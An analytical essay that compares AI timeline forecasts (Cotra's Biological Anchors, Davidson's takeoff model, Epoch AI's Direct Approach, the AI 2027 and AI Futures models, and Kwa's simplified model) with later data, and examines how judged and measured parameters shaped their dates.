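Forecasters can now compare the inputs of three well-known forecasts with several years of newer data. In the first, Ajeya Cotra adjusted a published estimate by judgement. In the second, a forecaster put newer measurements into Tom Davidson's model. In the third, the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some inputs to Epoch AI's model with values from a forecasting tournament. Nobody can score the forecast dates yet, because the AI they refer to hasn't arrived.

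### Cotra's adjustment to a published estimate

Cotra's 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, combined its biological estimates of the compute requirement into one weighted probability distribution. It then projected spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress to estimate when a developer could afford the training run. Its median forecast was 2053. According to Astral Codex Ten, most estimates under discussion by February 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

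For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found, from six models, that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved about every 16 months. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of her forecast. She had two other points of comparison. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months over 21 years. A 2013 study of six fields, which she knew only through someone else's summary, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

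She then lengthened the 16-month halving time. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers try to improve directly, whereas nobody can directly reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She finally assumed that efficiency would grow about 30% a year, which halves the compute needed every 32 months, twice the published time. She expected many readers to choose a different value and said some might reasonably shorten the halving time instead.

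Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Her figures for spending and compute per dollar were close, but she left out the growing length of training runs. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would multiply effective compute by 1.3 a year, and the actual figure was 3.0. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. Dividing out algorithmic progress gives an expected growth factor of about 2.8 a year for physical compute, against a measured 3.6. Her estimate of annual growth in effective compute was therefore too low by a factor of three, the product of a 2.3-fold error in algorithmic progress and a 1.3-fold error in physical compute.

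The simple formula from the first section can separate the source's error from the error Cotra added. Suppose physical compute grows 3.6 times a year and the gap is 12 OOMs, roughly the distance Astral Codex Ten has in mind:

| Algorithmic progress | Where the rate comes from | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times a year | Cotra's adjusted value | 17.9 years |
| 1.68 times a year | Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 15.4 years |
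| 1.9 times a year | The fastest rate Cotra cited (13 months) | 14.4 years |
| 3.0 times a year | Epoch AI's measurement | 11.6 years |
| 6 times a year | Epoch AI's later Rosetta Stone study | 9.0 years |

Cotra's full model gave later dates than this calculation, so only the differences between rows matter. The adjustment to the published figure added 2.5 years to the forecast, and the error in the figure itself added 3.7 years. A strict rule of entering published figures unchanged would have avoided about 40% of this delay, or less than 30% if the true rate is 6x per year.

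### Whether Cotra could have known better

In the comments on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Scott Alexander defends Cotra by saying that the study she relied on was the only usable one at the time. The table supports this. Even the fastest rate she cited gives a wait almost three years longer than the measured rate of 3.0 does, so she couldn't have fixed the input by choosing a different source.

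He also argues that rounding the published rate up instead of down would still have produced a date that was much too late. That depends on how far Cotra would have rounded it. She doubled the published halving time. If she had instead cut it in half, to 8 months, algorithmic progress would have been 2.8 times a year and the wait 12 years, almost exactly what the later measurement gives. But she would have needed a reason to do that, and all the reasons she had supported a slower rate.

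Some critics found the weak point before the data came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the algorithmic forecast depended on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing two years after Cotra, expected faster algorithmic progress and objected that using single values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute made the report's range of dates too narrow. The report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Distributions would have helped, although a distribution for algorithmic efficiency that covered only Cotra's published sources would have stopped at growth of 1.9 times a year.

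Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure might have settled the date in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed some other parameter to keep the result respectable. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them simply a faster algorithmic rate, so she had room to reach an earlier date. Cotra attributed most of those changes to further thought and conversation rather than to events. This is the worry about modeller discretion from the previous section, and the commenter admitted that it is hard to test. Cotra described her adjustment openly enough for others to undo it, which weakens the worry a little. One reader who disagreed with some of her values put in his own and got a date of about 2030.

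Others think the compute requirement, which they regard as the hard part of the problem, was the bigger mistake. One of the report's best-known admirers kept the framework but replaced the biological estimates with his own. Astral Codex Ten disagrees, arguing that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the result.

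At the growth rates in the first row of the table, lowering the requirement by one OOM makes the forecast a year and a half earlier. The requirement would have to be more than 4 OOMs too high to delay the forecast as much as her figure for algorithmic progress did. An error that large is quite possible, given that her anchors covered a much wider range, but nobody can check it until someone trains the system in question.

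In this comparison, judgement did better than measurement. The input that failed was algorithmic progress, which had a published measurement behind it. The spending input relied on the forecaster's judgement about what investors would do. One reader of the retrospective had attributed that judgement to a non-expert's misunderstanding of debt markets, but has since conceded that the forecaster was right. The blog's author recalls that she also predicted the size of the largest training run of 2025 almost exactly.

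### Davidson's model with newer inputs

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* extended Cotra's approach to include research done by AI. With its original settings, the interactive version of the model predicted that AI would be able to do all economic tasks by about 2040. In 2025 a forecaster whom Astral Codex Ten calls John Crox updated the model's inputs.

Under those settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's data implied growth of about 12-fold a year, with physical compute growing at least fourfold and algorithms improving threefold. Entering the new rates moved the forecast date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

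In the simple formula, a change from 2.5 to 12 would cut the wait by almost two-thirds. It had less effect here, probably because the model limits training to 10% of the world's chips. Developers who expand faster reach that limit sooner, and after that their compute grows only as fast as chip supply and efficiency. Under the original settings, growth also sped up later anyway, once AI became useful enough to attract huge investment.

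The model calculates the rate of algorithmic progress from research inputs, so the measured rate couldn't be entered directly. Davidson's setting for returns to software is 1.25, so each doubling of researchers and computing power produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox kept this setting and solved for the input growth that would reproduce the measured rate. Research inputs had to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3, the measured yearly growth in efficiency.

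Nobody measured the 2.4-fold growth in inputs. If returns were 1.0 instead, inputs would have to grow threefold to give the same past progress. Both versions fit Epoch AI's figure equally well, but they give different forecasts once AI joins the research. A tenfold increase in inputs would make algorithms 18 times as efficient in the original version and 10 times as efficient with returns of 1.0. The external estimate therefore set the model's recent rate of progress, but the forecast also depended on the returns parameter.

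Crox's second change concerned the requirement. He estimated that the AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. He relied on indirect evidence. On a set of research engineering tasks from METR, the best agents scored about as well as human experts when both had four hours. Interviews with AI researchers suggested that programming would be automated first. As a check, Crox reasoned that if the share were 1%, a researcher earning $500,000 a year might pay around $500 a month for AI tools, which seemed, if anything, too low.

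Davidson's model puts about 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Crox estimated that the leading systems of 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP. If AI at that level can do 2.5% of tasks, full automation requires about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, compared with 10^36 in the original settings. This change alone moved the forecast date from 2040 to 2032.

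| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Growth rates from Epoch AI | Late 2034 |
| Share of research that AI can already do | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Astral Codex Ten describes Epoch's numbers as bringing the model's date to 2030, but these measured inputs account for only three to five years of the eleven-year shift, depending on which change is applied first. The guess accounts for the rest. A reader told only that the model now used Epoch AI's data would think the new date was much better grounded than it was.

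The exact percentage makes little difference. If automation rises smoothly with the logarithm of effective compute, using 1% or 10% instead of 2.5% changes the requirement by at most an OOM, or about a year of growth at 12-fold a year. Most of the effect came from replacing a requirement derived from biology with one derived from current AI and Davidson's 6-OOM gap, which any figure in that range would have done. That gap is a judgement based on evidence such as how animals' abilities vary with brain size.

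Crox then made a further adjustment by hand, slowing compute growth from 4x a year to 2.5x by about 2030, because growth at the measured rate would soon require individual companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Algorithmic progress slowed too, at half the rate. He worked out three scenarios in a spreadsheet, with full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. The average was about 2030.

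The earliest scenario has already failed, or will within weeks. In that scenario, AI would reach the top of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by around the end of 2025 and do all economic tasks by the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a FrontierMath score of about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, and finds no large effect of AI on employment or output so far. The scenario was less than a year early on the benchmark but much further off on the economy, where the path from effective compute to finished work depends on parameters that Epoch AI's data don't cover.

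### Epoch AI's model with forecasters' answers

The third case did the reverse of the second and replaced data with opinions. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar put answers from a 2022 tournament into Epoch AI's Direct Approach. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and 89 experts, not all of them in AI. They worked in teams for four months, gave reasons for their forecasts and tried to improve each other's.

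With Epoch AI's defaults, the median date for transformative AI was 2036, and the probability of it by 2050 was 70%. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median was 2065 and the probability 38%. With the experts' inputs, they were 2052 and 49%.

| Input | Epoch AI's default | Superforecasters | Experts | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, times a year | 1.6 to 4.5 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 3 to 6 |
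| Cost of the largest run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | Probably over $200 million (2024) |
| Growth in that cost, times a year | 1.34 to 1.91 | 1.06 to 1.11 | 1.06 to 1.20 | 3.5 |

The post gives the default for algorithmic progress as 0.21 to 0.65 OOM a year in two places and as 0.35 to 0.75 OOM (2.2 to 5.6 times) a year in a third. Epoch AI used both ranges in 2023, one after the other, so the post probably mixes two versions of the model. Both ranges are well above the forecasters' values, so the comparison still holds, but it is unclear which range produced the median of 2036.

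The later figure for cost growth is Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models since 2020. At that rate, a $60 million training run in 2023 would be followed by one of about $210 million in 2024. Epoch AI's default growth rates were again too low, and the actual rate was far above the top of their range.

Spending growth affected the median date most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters' values imply that the largest training run of 2050 will cost between $180 million and $530 million. AI companies reached the lower end of that range about 25 years before 2050.

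In fairness to the forecasters, the growth rate came from their answers for 2024 and 2050, and nobody expects costs to rise 3.5-fold every year for 26 years. They also stopped updating their answers in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Some had noticed that the cost of the largest runs seemed to have levelled off at around $10 million. Others expected a shortage of training text, or thought that companies would "come to their senses" and stop spending so much. A minority followed Cotra and correctly predicted rapid growth until technology companies' budgets set a limit.

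The algorithmic estimate has a different problem. Forecasters in the tournament predicted how much more efficient image classifiers would become relative to AlexNet, the measure Hernandez and Brown had used. One team observed that nobody had sent new results to OpenAI's public list of efficient models, and others gave low forecasts because they thought researchers might stop working on this particular target. Those are good reasons to expect slow progress on the question as worded, but they have little to do with how fast language models were improving. A modeller who used the answers as the general rate of algorithmic progress was therefore partly relying on predictions about whether researchers would submit new results to the list.

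The teams knew the published trend, and some explicitly extrapolated it from a 44-fold gain by 2019 to a 382-fold gain by 2024. But the top of the experts' range, 1.7 times a year, roughly matches the old 16-month halving time, and the superforecasters' whole range is below that rate. Like Cotra, the teams saw a measured rate that was already too low for frontier AI and mostly expected even slower progress.

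This comparison doesn't cleanly separate data from judgement, because Epoch AI set its defaults in 2023, using research that the forecasters hadn't seen. The intervals aren't equivalent either, since Epoch AI's are 80% intervals, while Hadshar built the others from the forecasters' median answers for the 5th and 95th percentiles. Results varied between runs of the model, so the post averages five runs for each figure. It leaves out three results later than 2100, which it attributes to a glitch after consulting Epoch AI.

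The forecasters themselves thought transformative AI was much less likely than the 2065 and 2052 dates imply. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and the experts gave 16%, while the model gave 53% and 65% using their inputs. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Most of their disagreement with Epoch AI was therefore about the compute requirement, the equations or what counts as transformative, and better data on growth rates would not have resolved it.

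### One family of models in one period

In each of the three cases, later data pointed to faster growth than the original inputs had. Three independent cases would agree by chance one time in four if both directions were equally likely, and these cases are far from independent. Davidson took the distribution for the requirement from Cotra, and the tournament's question about algorithms used the same measure of progress as Cotra's main source. All three comparisons also rely on Epoch AI's estimates of what happened, so an error in those estimates would affect all three.

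The later data also come from years in which AI advanced quickly, so anyone who had raised a published growth rate, for good reasons or bad, would now look wise. Compute-based forecasts have also erred in the opposite direction, by predicting AI too early. In 1990, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. Astral Codex Ten attributes this error to confusing the compute needed to run such a system with the much larger amount needed to train it.

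Only Cotra's case isolates the effect of adjusting an external estimate, because we know both the published value and what she changed it to. One harmful adjustment is weak evidence against adjusting in general. The case against using the published figure unchanged is about as strong, since that figure caused more of the delay than her adjustment did. We can say with more confidence that each group used a published figure for image classifiers, or something lower, as a guide to AI in general.

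Forecasts made without these models have had similar problems. Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

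The record is better for people who follow the field closely and forecast only a year ahead. Epoch AI scored a survey about AI in 2025 and found the median forecast about right on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now, so the underestimates mainly concerned capabilities and revenue.

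A forecast's score can depend on the choice of baseline. The 80% time horizon has grown at 1.04 times the pace of an *AI 2027* trajectory that the AI Futures Project calculated with its April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory it originally published, in a graph that contained an error. A critic and a defender could each cite a correct figure and still disagree about whether AI was ahead of the scenario or well behind it.

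Cotra's recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress, and these errors did not come from a study of image classifiers. In January 2026 she predicted how far the time horizon on software tasks would rise during the year. By early March, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence, the prediction already looked clearly too conservative.

Todd attributes similar errors in his own forecasts to the choice of trend. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts about halfway between the new trend and the older one. If the faster trend continues, the error from using the midpoint compounds each year. If the time horizon had grown threefold a year before 2024 and grew tenfold a year afterwards, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale would be about 5.5-fold a year. After two years, a forecaster who used the midpoint would expect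 a 30-fold increase, whereas the faster trend gives 100-fold.

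## Parameters that nobody has measured

Some factors that could matter a great deal to a timeline have no published estimate for a modeller to borrow. For example, nobody has measured how capable an AI must be before a company could do without its programmers, or how much faster AI research would go if AI did most of it. A modeller who thinks such a factor is important can:

- leave it out, which gives the same result as including it with a value that has no effect
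- guess its size
- run the model with the lowest and highest plausible values and report both results
- rebuild the model around something that people can measure.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, mostly guessed its model's parameters in 2025. Critics objected, and by the summer of 2026 it had rebuilt part of the model around quantities better supported by data.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

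The scenario came with a model of when AI would take over an AI company's coding. Its simpler version extrapolated METR's time horizon, starting from 15-minute tasks at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, thought AI would need a horizon of ten years of human work to do this, while the other thought six weeks would be enough. The underlying doubling time stayed the same in roughly 40% of simulations, and in about as many, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

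If T is the first doubling time and each later one is r times as long as the one before it, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

Six weeks of work is about a thousand times the starting horizon, and ten years is about 80,000 times. Leaving out any further speed-up from AI's help with research, the waits are:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Wait for a six-week horizon | Wait for a ten-year horizon | Wait for an infinite horizon |
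|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

Leaving out the speed-up is the same as using the top row, where the wait for a ten-year horizon is twice as long as in the 10% row. But the 10% isn't based on data, and the original model used it without any uncertainty. At that value, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

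The case for some speed-up is mostly conceptual. Going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to take fewer new skills than going from one day to two. Lifland finds this more convincing for much longer tasks, such as going from 100 years to 1,000. The AI Futures Project also argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. There was also a little empirical evidence, as the horizon had doubled about every 3.5 months in the most recent data, compared with every seven months since 2019.

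A computational physicist who blogs as titotal reviewed the model's code in mid-2025 and found little support for this curve. AI has fewer worked examples of long tasks to learn from, so these tasks may be harder for AI than the comparison with people suggests. An AI that beats people at everything doesn't necessarily have an infinite horizon, because METR scores an AI on whether it completes a task, and it could still fail more often as tasks get longer. The *AI 2027* write-up had acknowledged this. The recent faster growth could also have been a one-time gain from new training methods.

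titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements to show how little the data settled. Both curves had three adjustable parameters, grew faster than exponentially, and fit about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

More data have not settled the shape of the trend. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found that two separate straight lines best fit three of them. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that keep getting steeper also fit well. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The choice between straight lines and a steepening curve matters far more for 2030 than for the years with data, because a steepening curve implies further acceleration, while two straight lines imply that the change of pace has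 already happened.

The model's second source of acceleration was AI's growing help with research, which it applied to every simulation, including those with a constant underlying doubling time. titotal ran the equation backwards and found that it made AI progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Another critic suspected double counting, because the recent rise in METR's trend could be evidence for faster research or for a trend that steepens by itself, but it can't fully support both.

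### What Lifland defended and what he conceded

Lifland replied that forecasting AI is important, and that a forecast covering all the significant factors has to use intuitive estimates for some of them. Publishing those estimates lets people see and criticise the reasoning, which they can't do if a forecaster just names a date. He thought the model was the least bad timelines model available. He said that without any self-steepening trend, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would fall significantly but stay above 10%.

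The sharpest criticism in the discussion was that the authors had tuned the free parameters until the model's output matched their intuitions. The critic would give those intuitions some weight as the opinions of people with good track records, but not as the result of extrapolating trends. A defender of the scenario partly agreed, and thought readers should treat the model as a check that the authors' views didn't contradict known trends.

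Lifland said he had tried not to tune the parameters but had probably done so implicitly to some extent, and he agreed that having so many parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also pointed out that the modelling had changed the team's minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his forecast to 2028 largely because of it. The team paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped one argument for the speed-up that titotal had shown to be wrong, and admitted that a widely shared graph didn't represent the model's typical output. Lifland first wrote that the criticism wouldn't move his median much, then edited this to say it plausibly would.

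Both sides had a good point. Leaving a factor out is also an assumption, and in the table above it is an extreme one. But a guess that largely determines the date should be the first thing readers see, with results for several values beside it, and the original write-up didn't do that. One participant went further and suggested that if a forecaster can't say why a parameter's median should be 40 and not 50, the forecast should cover both. That would show how little anyone knew, but the range of dates would often be too wide to be useful.

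### Thirty-three parameters

The group's replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, has 33 parameters. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks as effective compute grows. This speeds up experiments, which improve algorithms and raise effective compute further. AI also gradually acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them.

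The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One parameter is how much faster research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour but no additional computing power. Its 90% interval runs from 2 to about 200 times.

The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model's. Most of the change came from modeling AI's help with research differently, which had a larger effect than the data that had come in since April. The forecast had therefore depended heavily on equations that no dataset had determined.

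The self-steepening trend remained as a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, changing this one value could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that anyone could determine the value, because the time horizon itself is too poorly defined.

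### Kwa's eight

Kwa rebuilt the model without the time horizon and cut the number of parameters to eight. Two equations do most of the work:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = v × ln(C × S / E)

S is the efficiency of algorithms, so dS/dt is how fast they improve. C is compute, and C × S is effective compute. L is the amount of human labour, and f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each one gets L / (1 − f) of labour. If AI does half the tasks, people can put twice as much work into each of the others, and if it does 99%, 100 times as much.

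The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and both are well below 1. If α is 0.2, going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies labour on the remaining tasks by 50 but makes algorithms improve only about 2.2 times as fast. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises from there.

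| Parameter | Kwa's range or path |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
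| Compute | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa describes these parameter values as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". The project took about 15 hours. The note gives its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

To make the forecast later, Kwa assumed that algorithms don't improve faster than their inputs allow, that AI never does quite 100% of the work, and that extra output on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage on the others. These choices act as a rough bound. If powerful AI still arrives in the early 2030s under these assumptions, the result can't depend on a self-steepening trend or on AI researchers with superhuman taste. However, the equations also allow unlimited compute to produce unlimited progress even with a fixed amount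 of labour, which makes the forecast earlier.

The model's predicted date depends most on 1/v and β. To go from 50% to 99% automation, effective compute has to rise about a thousandfold if 1/v is 1.5 and about 240-millionfold if it is 4.2. At the initial growth rate of 13 times a year, those increases take 2.7 and 7.5 years. Kwa found that a β of 0.9 still gave a median of 2034, and that slow automation pushed the median into 2036 only if 1/v was above 3.6. Kwa concluded that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. Labour's share of the returns made little difference, because labour and compute both grow so quickly in the model.

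Replacing the time horizon reduced a gap of 21 years to about five. The important unknown is now the relationship between effective compute and automation. Nobody has measured that either, but people could. Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies over time, listing what AI automates each year, and giving older models the jobs that people now give to newer ones. Kwa couldn't test the model on the past, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

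### Why borrowed values don't confirm each other

Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". That is true of the equations, since removing most of them left the date in the same few years. It is much weaker evidence about the inputs, because Kwa took the ranges from other timeline models and approximated the AI Futures Model's own path for compute after 2030. If that path is wrong, both forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

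A guess that three modellers use is still only one guess. Borrowing also tends to hide where a number came from. One modeller offers a value tentatively, a second cites it, and a third finds two published models that agree. Modellers can avoid this by tracing each value back to a measurement or to the person who first guessed it, and counting that origin once.

### Returns to software research, a partly measured parameter

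Between a measured rate and a pure guess are parameters that start from data and then need large corrections. The best-documented example is r, the returns to software research, in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. (It has no connection with the r in the horizon formula above.)

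The value 1 is special once AI does all the research. Better software then means more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, even with no new chips. If it is below 1, each takes longer and progress slows. In the model,

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p, about 0.3, is how strongly extra researchers working in parallel speed things up. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. At 3.6 it takes 14% less, and at 0.4 it takes 37% more. The model also lowers r as software approaches its limits, so no acceleration lasts forever.

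The data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated an r of about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden then made five adjustments:

| Step | Reason | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Measured in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Doubled | Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Raised by 45% | The starting figure leaves out gains made after pretraining | 4 |
| Lowered by a quarter | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
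| Multiplied by 9/16 | Researchers would have no new scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Lowered by 0.5 | Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final range, 0.4 to 3.6, simply runs from a third of the median to three times the median. It gives a probability of nearly 60% that r is above 1.

The result is close to the measured figure because the corrections nearly cancel, and dropping any of the large ones changes the answer. Leaving out the doubling for capability lowers r to about 0.6, at which progress would slow, and leaving out the adjustment for hardware raises it to about 2.1. Evidence for the doubling ranged from a factor of 1.7 in small machine-learning experiments to 2.5 in studies of human productivity. The ratio 9/16 compares two halving times for image classifiers, one of which is the 16 months from the OpenAI study that Cotra used.

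Davidson and Houlden list every step, so a reader who rejects one can redo the arithmetic. They also warn that guesswork strongly affects their results. A modeller who copied and cited only the median would make five judgements look like a measurement.

### Replacing guesses with data in 2026

The AI Futures Project began updating its forecasts about once a quarter. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because METR had revised its measurements and tested new models.

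Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement required this change, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. Lifland's forecast moved at least as far without such a change, so the new doubling time probably accounts for most of the shift.

In the summer the group made a bigger change and stopped relying mainly on the time horizon. Its members still disagreed about how steeply the trend would rise, and they weren't sure that any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. They now gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up the work of programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1:

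wait = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Changing one value at a time gives:

| Assumption | Wait for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 months |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months |
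| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |

The required uplift is still a guess, but raising it by more than half adds only four months to the forecast. The most troublesome input is now the present uplift, which can be studied because it already exists.

How much AI speeds up developers has proved hard to study. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A later round showed some evidence of a speed-up, but METR (2026) called it very weak evidence about the size, because the participating developers weren't representative. Those who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Kokotajlo used the low end of the newer results, 1.04, as a rough lower limit.

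Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Taken literally, these figures imply that uplift minus 1 had doubled every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually good for its date, and then to 5 months out of deference to colleagues. The group argued that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the growth rate much unless it had increased over time. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

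Uplift for individuals also differs from uplift for a whole company. In a July note on Anthropic's code output, METR (2026) pointed out that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function, and that people now produce a lot of low-value code they would not have written before. Research also depends on compute, which AI tools don't increase. The note also includes a guess that research and development as a whole would go twice as fast once individual researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. In Kwa's equation, that would require an α of 0.55, well above the 0.1 to 0.35 that Kwa's own ranges imply. Nobody has measured α, and two people at METR disagreed considerably about it.

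The summer update added a third method, based on the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue is the easiest of the three inputs to observe, but someone must still guess how much a company would earn when its AI could replace all its programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three methods, which share the rest of the model. The group acknowledged that its members might have favoured values that confirmed their views. They had tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift values.

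The update also corrected double counting. The model had treated the current rate of progress as what people would achieve without AI, and then added AI's help. By 2026 the group thought AI was already contributing noticeably to the observed rate, so the old method predicted dates that were too early. Any modeller who combines recent growth rates with a feedback loop has to make the same correction.

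### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* comes closest to measuring the feedback itself. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, where they interviewed researchers and had access to training data and results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

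The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that growth on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's range is wider than this interval because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and because growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as very uncertain.

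Earlier guesses had mostly been lower. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave a median of 8%. The top of METR's range reached a factor of three in 2026, though for a different measure. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, whose private estimates the AI Futures Project had used, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

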